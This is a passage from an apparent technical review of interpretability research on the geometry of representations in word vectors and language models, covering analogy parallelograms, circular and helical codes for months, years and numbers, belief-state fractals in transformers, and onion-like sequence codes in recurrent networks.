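| king | 1 | 0.71 |
| queen | 1 | −0.71 |
| man | −1 | 0.71 |
| woman | −1 | −0.71 |

King − man + woman is (1, −0.71), which is queen.

The logarithm is essential because it turns a product of influences into a sum. Without it, the table of ratios also contains the term 0.2 (rᵢgᵢ)(rⱼgⱼ), which gives every word a third coordinate, 0.45rg, equal to 0.45 for king and woman and −0.45 for queen and man. In that coordinate, king − man + woman is 1.34, far from queen's −0.45. Using Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the logarithms did better on Mikolov's 19,544 test analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, and that the accuracy of the logarithm-based vectors levelled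 off as the number of dimensions grew.

### Where the analogies fail

The standard test makes analogies look more exact than they are because it excludes king, man and woman as answers when finding the word nearest to king − man + woman. Linzen showed in 2016 that without this rule, the nearest word is often one of the inputs, typically king.

The sum king + (woman − man) lies at distance L from king, where L is the length of the offset woman − man. Suppose the true offset, queen − king, has the same length but its direction differs by an angle φ. The sum is then 2L sin(φ/2) from queen, so queen is nearer than king only if φ is below 60 degrees. Once king is excluded, queen can be the answer with a much looser match, provided that no other word is closer. A high score can therefore partly reflect that queen was already one of king's nearest neighbours.

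In a related criticism, Rogers and colleagues showed in 2017 that the method's success depends on how similar the words' vectors already are. The method works well for a few kinds of relation, such as singular and plural or country and capital, and poorly for many others, such as synonyms. The attribute model predicts parallelograms only for relations that change a word's neighbours in the same way regardless of its other attributes, so such unevenness is to be expected. Korchinski and colleagues also define accuracy more strictly than the standard test, requiring the right answer to be the closest word in the entire vocabulary.

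### When analogies emerge

Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese showed in 2025 that a factorisation problem with an exact solution approximates word2vec's training. The model learns the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. (A matrix only stretches its eigenvectors, each by a factor called its eigenvalue.) An analogy can succeed only after the model has learned the eigenvectors that separate the analogy's words.

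Korchinski and colleagues varied the number of dimensions instead of the training time. In their model with d attributes, d dimensions are enough to solve every analogy if one uses the logarithm, and attributes with strong effects on neighbouring words take up the first dimensions. This contradicts an earlier theory in which word meanings spread equally in all directions. That theory implies equal eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues measured on Wikipedia vary widely.

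The model also explains why analogies still worked after Chiang and colleagues (2020) removed from a corpus every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as king and queen. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and the co-occurrence matrix has 65,536 entries. Removing the co-occurrences of each word with its opposite-sex counterpart changes only 256 of them. This disturbance is at most of order 16, while the eigenvalues that carry the attributes are of order 256. The vector for "king" barely changes, because thousands of other entries also contain information about sex. When Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries for Wikipedia to zero, accuracy fell only slightly.

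The explanations above attribute the pattern to the text, but *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) attributes it to the training method. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, linear representations of concepts follow from the loss function and the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to settle on particular solutions among the many that fit the data.

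### Why the months form a circle

Unlike an attribute such as "royal", which has two values, the time of year has many, and they wrap around. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often month names occurred within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. They divided each pair's excess over its chance frequency by the average of the observed and chance frequencies, which gives a number close to the PMI. For a pair that occurs twice as often as expected by chance, this number is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69.

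To a good approximation, the result depended only on the interval between the two months. January and February had about the same value as November and December. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the value about the same. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked it on a smaller Wikipedia corpus, where the average value for each interval explained 87% of the variation among pairs of months.

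With translation symmetry, the 12 × 12 table of similarities is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Let c₀ be a month's similarity to itself, c₁ its similarity to each neighbour, c₂ to months two away, and so on. To find the eigenvectors, try a wave that completes k cycles in a year, v(m) = cos(θm) with θ = 2πk/12. The two neighbours of month m contribute

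c₁ [cos(θ(m + 1)) + cos(θ(m − 1))] = 2c₁ cos θ cos(θm)

This is the original wave multiplied by a constant. The same happens at every other interval, so the matrix only rescales the wave. The sine wave sin(θm) is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. A circulant matrix therefore has sines and cosines as eigenvectors whatever the similarities are. The similarities determine only the eigenvalues, which set the size of each wave.

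Suppose that each month has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to each neighbour and 0 to the rest. The eigenvalue for k cycles per year is then 1 + cos(2πk/12):

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2 | 3% |
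| 6 | 0.00 | 1 | 0% |

The eigenvector for zero cycles has the same entry for every month, and centring removes it. The leading pair of eigenvectors then gives month m the coordinates cos(30°m) and sin(30°m), up to a common scale. These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

The months also vary outside this plane. The next pair of components traces a circle twice a year, so January and July coincide on it. In Wikipedia, similarity between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval instead of stopping after one month, which makes the slowest wave stand out more. Its eigenvalue can approach four times that of the twice-yearly wave, compared with 1.24 times in the example. The third principal component still bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers have compared to a Pringle crisp. Modell and Rubin-Delanchy had already found such a bend in Mistral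 7B's weekday and month circles, although the usual two-dimensional plots don't show it.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The word "may" was out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma's activations when the model received the month names alone, but this distortion faded over the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

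This derivation does not show whether the month circle is a single feature. In the earlier example with one direction per weekday, the dot products also form a circulant matrix, which is why PCA found a circle. Since dot products determine a shape, seven atomic features and one two-dimensional feature with overtones can produce identical points.

### Years bend into a horseshoe

How often two years co-occur also depends on the time between them, but 1700 is not next to 2020. The table of similarities therefore does not wrap around, and the waves have to fit an interval with two ends.

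Let t run from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest, and let the similarity between years t and t′ fall as exp(−|t − t′|/σ). With σ = 1, Karkada and colleagues' equations give a first coordinate proportional to sin(2.03t) and a second proportional to cos(3.29t) minus its average. The first separates early years from late ones, and the second is equal at both ends and highest in the middle, so together they place the years along a horseshoe. Later components oscillate faster and add ripples to the curve. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia follow these curves except for kinks at the two world wars, which receive so much coverage that they break the symmetry.

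The waves also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could use a linear probe to read dates from activations that lie on a curve. A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues prove that, on a periodic scale, the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of components the probe can use. On a two-dimensional map, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√r.

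They tested the map with 48 US states. If the similarity of two states depends only on their distance, the leading components should vary slowly from one side of the country to the other, and they did in word vectors, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. But for Gemma, they left out the first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Co-occurrence is one of several influences on a language model's activations.

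### The months without their own statistics

If the months formed a circle only because month names occur together, removing those co-occurrences should destroy the circle. The abstract of Karkada and colleagues' paper describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment, they instead set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance and left the rest of the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words as it was. This is a milder change, because deleting sentences would also have altered the counts for the other words in them.

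Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had erased. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. A small table with only the months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

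The explanation resembles the one for king and queen. Suppose that N words vary with the season, each with its own peak. If their PMI depends only on the interval between their peaks, the full N × N table is circulant. Its leading eigenvectors are waves, and their eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. Erasing the entries for pairs of months changes at most 144 numbers however large N is, so it hardly affects these waves. Vectors with N dimensions could reproduce the edited table exactly, including its zeros for pairs of months, and the circle would disappear. Vectors with fewer dimensions have to approximate the table using the pattern that many words share.

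If seasonality and yes-or-no attributes both affect co-occurrence, and do so independently, the logarithm again turns the product of their effects into a sum. Karkada and colleagues show that the circle and the parallelograms then lie in orthogonal subspaces. This matches the separate subspaces that Engels and colleagues assumed.

The proofs cover only word vectors, and the comparisons with Gemma are observational, as nobody in this work retrained a language model on altered text. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues conclude that this is why they predict the relative sizes of the waves better than the absolute sizes.

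### Circles from helpful interference

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also starts from correlated words but explains the circle by compression. Its network receives a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. It squeezes the list x into m numbers and rebuilds it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each word has its own column wᵢ in W, so the rebuilt value of word i is

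ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ over all other words j + bᵢ )

The middle term is interference from other words. This interference can help when two words often occur together, although in the standard picture of superposition it is noise. For example, "December" adds to the reconstructed value of "Christmas", which is usually correct. When all the months appear in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

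A network that uses interference also needs smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to about 10,000 if it gives 10,000 words separate directions of about unit length, but only 1,000 if it projects the words onto the 1,000 strongest patterns in the data. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection. In a network with m = 1,000, the months formed a circle in W, as they did when the researchers applied PCA directly to the text data. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

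Whether the circle appears depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a small artificial version with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network kept the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to separate them, and with twelve it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction. In the text network, the month circle also disappeared as the number of dimensions, m, grew, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement up to a larger m.

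The same work describes shapes that correlations in the data cannot explain. One network was trained to predict the direction from one US city to another. Every pair of cities appeared only once, so there was no co-occurrence pattern to copy, yet a linear probe could place held-out cities on the map with an R² of 0.98. The network needed these coordinates for its task: accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers replaced everything except the coordinates with averages, but was 22% without the coordinates. Circles in networks trained on modular addition arise in a similar way. A circle or a map may come from the data or from the task, and the shape alone is not enough to tell which.

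### Distance along the curve

Modell and Rubin-Delanchy ask what distance on such a curve means. They take the concept as given and define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates with distance measured in days. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, that the vectors change continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d².

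From this they prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. For two unit vectors u and v,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

When d is small, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative. The two vectors are therefore about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart, and adding up many small steps gives the length of any path. This holds even if the curve bends through many dimensions, though we can then learn little about the concept from the straight-line distance between the curve's ends.

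They estimated the position of each twentieth-century year along the curve in GPT-2-small by following links between nearby activations. The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order. They also suggest why the bends might benefit a network. A weighted sum can read off little besides the year from an arc in a plane, but when the curve winds through more dimensions, the next layer can compute many other functions of the year in one linear step.

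### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the Fourier argument from shifts along a line or a circle to other groups of moves. A group is a set of moves that one can combine and undo, such as moving every month forward by some number of places. If a group of moves leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the coordinates of the word vectors come from the group's irreducible representations. These are built from the smallest families of functions in which every move turns each function into a combination of functions from the same family. For the calendar, each family is a sine and a cosine of the same frequency.

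Musical chords have a richer symmetry. Transposition shifts every note by the same interval, and inversion flips the intervals, which turns major chords into minor ones. In 371 Bach chorales, a table with both symmetries explained 82% of the variation in how often the 24 major and minor triads occurred near each other. The theory predicts that the major and minor chords form two interleaved circles, and the leading plane of the chord vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. The chords followed the circle of fifths, which musicians use to describe how closely keys are related.

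Stars and constellations provide a test on a language model. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked models about objects that are close together in the sky and found that the activations for 188 of them lay on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the families of functions are the spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The slowest-varying family consists of the coordinates x, y and z, which form the sphere itself. The next has five members, such as xy and x² − y², so the sphere should have overtones, as the month circle does.

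In the activations of Mistral Large 2, the first four components corresponded mainly to the slowest family and the next four to the second. The counts differ from three and five partly because the first component mostly separates stars from constellations. Five of seven models showed the same order. But the angle between two objects accounted for only about half of the variation in their similarity, which means much of the structure has another source.

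Evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. A general Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky. Storan and colleagues then searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was significant. Vectors from these books matched the true sphere with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the language model. Some agreement was to be expected, since the books were chosen for this correlation. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap with the model. The model may well have been trained on that much, but nobody has checked its training data.

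### Where the accounts differ

The two accounts predict different effects of model size. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, a wider embedding keeps the circle and adds overtones, as long as the months' own statistics are intact. In the compression account, a wider embedding lets the months move apart until they are orthogonal. The predictions differ because word2vec's vectors have to reproduce similarities, while the compressing network has to recover each word separately. Language models do neither exactly. Training them at several widths on the same text, with and without weight decay, would show which account describes them better.

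Distances between nearby years could distinguish between two other accounts. If similarity falls exponentially with the interval between years, the squared distance between their vectors grows in proportion to that interval, so years four apart are about twice as far from each other as adjacent years. Under Modell and Rubin-Delanchy's smoothness assumption, they are about four times as far apart. The comparison has to use many components, because a curve made of only a few slow waves is smooth at short intervals under either account.

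Testing Jiang and colleagues' theory requires a different experiment. If parallelograms come mainly from gradient descent, changing the training method should affect them more than changing the word statistics does.

None of these accounts shows that a model uses the month circle. Karkada and colleagues' word vectors contain the circle even though the factorisation that produced them does not involve answering questions about dates.

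## Small networks trained on data of known structure

Some small networks are trained to answer questions, so researchers can study both the shapes that appear and how the network uses them. The best-known task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 gives 3. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on this task arrange the numbers on a circle. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues showed how a one-layer transformer uses several such circles. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle and adds the angles with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, reported that some networks instead average the two numbers' points on the circle, so finding a circle is not enough to tell which method a network uses. Pretrained language models also represent numbers with sines and cosines.

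When researchers know the structure of the data, they can make predictions about the activations that could turn out to be wrong. Without such a prediction, someone searching a language model for interesting shapes may accept any shape that looks meaningful. The most detailed predictions so far are about networks that must infer the hidden state of a random process.

### Hidden states and beliefs

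A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot be sure of the state, but can assign each state a probability. This list of probabilities, called the observer's belief state, contains all the information in the past tokens that helps predict future ones.

One such process, Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. In one version, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. Before any letter arrives, all three states are equally likely. If the first letter is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

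Suppose the next letter is B. The observer first allows for a possible move, then multiplies each probability by the chance that the state emits B, and finally rescales the results to add up to 1:

| State | Belief after A | After a possible move | Chance of B | Product | Belief after A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.850 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
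| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

In matrix form, let η be the belief, written as a row, and let entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. The update is then

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller one inside it. The letter A, for example, moves the corners to (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59), which enclose about 35% of the original area. The three letters give three triangles, which partly overlap. Adding a second letter gives nine smaller triangles, three inside each of the first three, and so on. The beliefs the observer can reach therefore form a fractal, made up of distorted copies of itself at ever smaller scales.

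### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer with four layers and 64 coordinates per activation to predict the next letter of this process. They never gave it the hidden states. They then computed the correct belief b for every possible context and fitted a linear map from the final activation x:

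b ≈ Wx + c

The map turned the activations into a close copy of the fractal. Its mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 in a probability.

A linear map from 64 coordinates to a triangle might produce a chosen picture by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fit was about as good when they found the map using only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it.

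Although the set of points is fractal, the beliefs can be read linearly from the activations. Each probability is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and two directions are enough to locate any belief in the triangle. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, built by hand for another process, that predicts perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear representation. Unlike the features in a sparse sum, a belief is present at every token.

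Experiments on Mess3 cannot show whether the network represents beliefs or only the probabilities of the next letter, because each is a linear function of the other. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later bits. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities.

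However, this second geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one vector, which the network never uses as a unit. The experiments also included no interventions, so they show that the beliefs are present in the activations but not that the network uses them to make predictions.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian updating is recursive because each belief depends on the previous one, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch on different versions of Mess3. The activations after the MLP formed a fractal that matched the correct beliefs, while those between attention and the MLP formed a fractal with a different shape.

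Attention adds up one vector for each earlier token. Piotrowski and colleagues proposed that it computes

prior + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − prior)

In the example above, seeing only A, one step ago, would justify the belief (0.77, 0.11, 0.11), and seeing only B would justify (0.075, 0.85, 0.075). The formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which includes a negative probability. The correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The formula closely matched the first fractal when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and matched it less well outside this range. The MLP then transforms the first fractal into the second, but nobody has yet given a similar formula for this step.

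A fractal by itself is weak evidence of Bayesian updating, since adding vectors with shrinking weights also produces one. The attention weights are stronger evidence. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token's influence on the belief should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. The attention weights shrank at about this rate, almost regardless of which tokens appeared.

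When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative. A process in state 1 is then less likely than average to be there one step later, but more likely than average to be there two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should be unable to follow this alternation. As expected, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions. Those with two heads succeeded by using vectors that pointed in opposite directions.

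### Several processes at once

Real text depends on many things that change at the same time. Suppose an observer follows two independent processes with two states each, and assigns probability p to the first state of one process and q to the first state of the other. The four combinations have probabilities pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). A network could represent this joint belief in three dimensions, or it could represent p and q separately in two. For five independent processes with three states each, the joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10.

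Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a joint or a factored representation. They ran five processes in parallel and gave each combination of the five outputs its own token, 432 in total, so that the tokens did not reveal the separate parts. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 coordinates, too few for a joint representation, but a network with 480 gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly orthogonal. Their individual dimensions added up to 14, and together they spanned 12.

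Three of the five processes were versions of Mess3. The other two, called Bloch Walks, belong to a wider class in which the vector that summarises the past need not be a list of probabilities. Linear maps recovered the predicted shapes for all five. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state forward, also tended to use the separate form, though less clearly at some network sizes.

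In a further experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. Since an observer cannot tell which tokens are random, beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. At every noise level, the transformer still compressed its activations to about ten dimensions early in training. The activations later expanded into more dimensions if the noise was strong, but at 20% noise they stayed close to ten.

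This supports the view that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces, and suggests that this can hold approximately even when features are not fully independent. However, in these processes each belief corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the next output, so the experiment, like the Mess3 experiment, cannot separate beliefs from next-token predictions.

The processes can also influence each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers two agents that respond to each other's outputs and proves that beliefs about them stay separable if they start uncorrelated. Transformers trained on such exchanges developed separate linear representations of the two beliefs.

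### Belief states in pretrained models

Pretrained language models can form similar representations without training on the process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs. They designed 30 of the HMMs for the study, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

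These scores overstate the evidence. In three of the four families of HMMs, the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before, probably because activations with thousands of coordinates preserve the most recent letters, which largely determine the belief. The extra accuracy on the real sequences is more informative. Across processes and models, it correlated with the amount theory predicts (r = 0.59 to 0.86). For two of the families, the activations also revealed more about the beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities do.

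Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs at the last ten positions, and the models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new beliefs. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. But next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so any change to them also changes part of the belief, and that part alone might explain the effect. When they changed the belief without changing the next-letter probabilities, probes could still detect the change in later layers. Whether such a change affects the models' predictions for later letters remains unresolved.

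The models may also have tracked the processes only roughly. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. Researchers also cannot compute the correct beliefs for ordinary text and compare them with the activations, because the hidden states behind such text are unknown.

### Storing a sequence like an onion

Some small networks learn codes that a linear probe cannot read, unlike the belief codes above. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that mark a token's position by the size of its vector, with a smaller scale for each later position. They compare this code to the layers of an onion.

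Take two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the network add the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

The four states lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. The first token changes only once along this line, so a linear probe can read it. The second token alternates between a and b. A linear probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum, which can split the line at only one point, so it cannot read the second token even though the state fully determines it.

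A network can read the sequence by peeling, which means identifying the first token from the larger coordinate and then subtracting that token's vector to find the second. In the state (1, 0.1), for example, the first token is a, and the remainder (0, 0.1) is 0.1b, so the second is b. The state is a weighted sum of vectors, so changing the second token from b to a requires adding 0.1 × (a − b) = (0.1, −0.1), whatever the first token is. In the terms that Garg and colleagues use, storage is linear, but linear accessibility fails.

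Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU keeps one state vector, and learned gates control how much of each coordinate the next token overwrites. To test for linear codes, the researchers looked for a rotation of the state that would give each position its own coordinates. They copied the coordinates for some positions from a run on another sequence and checked whether the output changed at exactly those positions. They then repeated the test with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion intervention instead added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the chosen position. The success rates depended strongly on the size of the state:

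| Coordinates in the state | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences without error, so a failure to learn the task does not explain why the linear interventions failed. Their gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, which would give each later token a smaller scale. In the largest network, different coordinates closed sharply at different positions. In the 64-coordinate network, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence in one step, but a probe that decoded and removed one token at a time was about 98% accurate.

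The onion intervention alone would not have established the code, because it also works on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position. The intervention is also more flexible than the two-token example. Every coordinate has its own learned scale for each position, so a token's vectors at different positions need not be exactly parallel.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use magnitudes because they lack room for a separate direction for every token at every position, which would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous outputs as input stored the positions in separate linear subspaces. Feeding each output back seems to matter because it lets the network remove one layer of the code before it reads the next. The code is suited to recalling a sequence in order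 and would be much less useful to a network that has to look up any position at any time.

### Why unrestricted maps prove too little

Non-linear maps seem a natural way to search for non-linear codes. Researchers can train an invertible function φ that turns an activation into new coordinates, replace some of these coordinates with their values from another run, and apply the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary activation. If the output then changes as it would under a proposed algorithm, the new coordinates appear to hold the algorithm's variables. The rotation that Csordás and colleagues used is the linear version of this method.

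*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with no limit on φ, this test can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always have different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps. When each input has its own activation, φ can act as a lookup table that recognises the two inputs in a swap and returns an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires.

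Sutter and colleagues found the problem in practice, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. A non-linear map φ matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random, untrained weights. It also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that could not do the task. The scores of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress during training more closely, although they sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

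Testing on new cases limits this freedom. The learned non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that interventions need an assumption about how networks encode information, and that there is no established rule for how complex a map may be.

The objection is weaker against onion codes, because Csordás and colleagues specified the form of their map in advance. For a state with 64 coordinates, the intervention has 2,176 learned numbers, about as many as the 2,016 needed to specify a rotation in 64 dimensions. However, the experimenters make the task easier by specifying which token to remove and which to insert. When they fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%, so the map's success depends on the scaling rule. A stricter test would fit the rule on the first six positions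 and check whether it predicts the scales of the last three.

Evidence for such codes in large models is scarce. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained language model both represents a variable non-linearly and uses that representation. A failed linear probe is not enough to show that a variable is represented non-linearly, because the representation may be linear when the variable is described differently, as it was for the Othello board.

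## How language models encode numbers

Language models learn much of their arithmetic from ordinary text, so researchers can't know in advance how a model will encode numbers. They have proposed four codes. A model might place numbers along a line in order of size, give each decimal digit its own circle, represent a number by waves with several periods, or combine a line and waves into a helix. These codes overlap, and some of the evidence for one fits the others equally well.

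### A line or a circle for each digit

A model could encode numbers along a line, with the number n represented as n times a fixed vector, so that adding two activations adds the numbers. The line could also be compressed, as on a logarithmic scale, where 10 is as far from 11 as 100 is from 110. Human perception works roughly this way. By Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the quantities they compare. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) studies the same law in language models.

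Encoding numbers only along a line seems too imprecise for exact arithmetic. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point out that the linear probes of Zhu and colleagues gave values that correlated well with the true numbers but were rarely exact. When the correct answer is 833, models are also more likely to give wrong answers such as 823 or 633 than 831 or 834, although noise on a line should produce the closer values. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94% of the time if the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. On a line, the pairs that differ only in the units should be much harder to compare.

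Levy and Geva trained probes that map an activation to a point on a circle, one circle for each digit, with the digit t at an angle of 36t degrees. Averaged over layer 3 onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into single digits, so the result does not depend on each digit having its own token. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below 20%. A single circle for all 2,000 numbers gave under 1%, which is unsurprising because neighbouring numbers on it are only 0.18 degrees apart.

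One experiment tested whether Llama uses its circular representations of digits by reversing both coordinates of one digit's circle at layer 3. This rotates the digit by 180 degrees, which should add 5 to it modulo 10. For example, changing the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should give 325. The model gave the exact intended number in only 10–15% of cases, though about half of its answers were close. A similar intervention on a linear code succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The model therefore uses something like these circles, but it either has other copies of the number or had already moved some of the information elsewhere.

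### Waves for size and for remainders

A Fourier feature is a sine and cosine pair that gives a number's phase within a fixed period. The phase for period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the phase for period 10 gives the last digit. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong Fourier features with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL after further training on sums of two numbers up to 260. These features appeared both in the vectors for number tokens and in the scores that the layers contribute to each possible answer. The period of 2.5 is an overtone of 10, since any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

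Zhou and colleagues then changed the outputs of the attention layers or the MLPs just enough to stop them contributing waves of chosen periods to the answer scores. Without this filtering, the model answered 99.7% of test sums correctly.

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods (about 10 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
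| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long-period components in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short-period components in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The model thus uses long-period components to approximate the size of the answer and short-period components to determine the exact number.

### The helix and a worked sum

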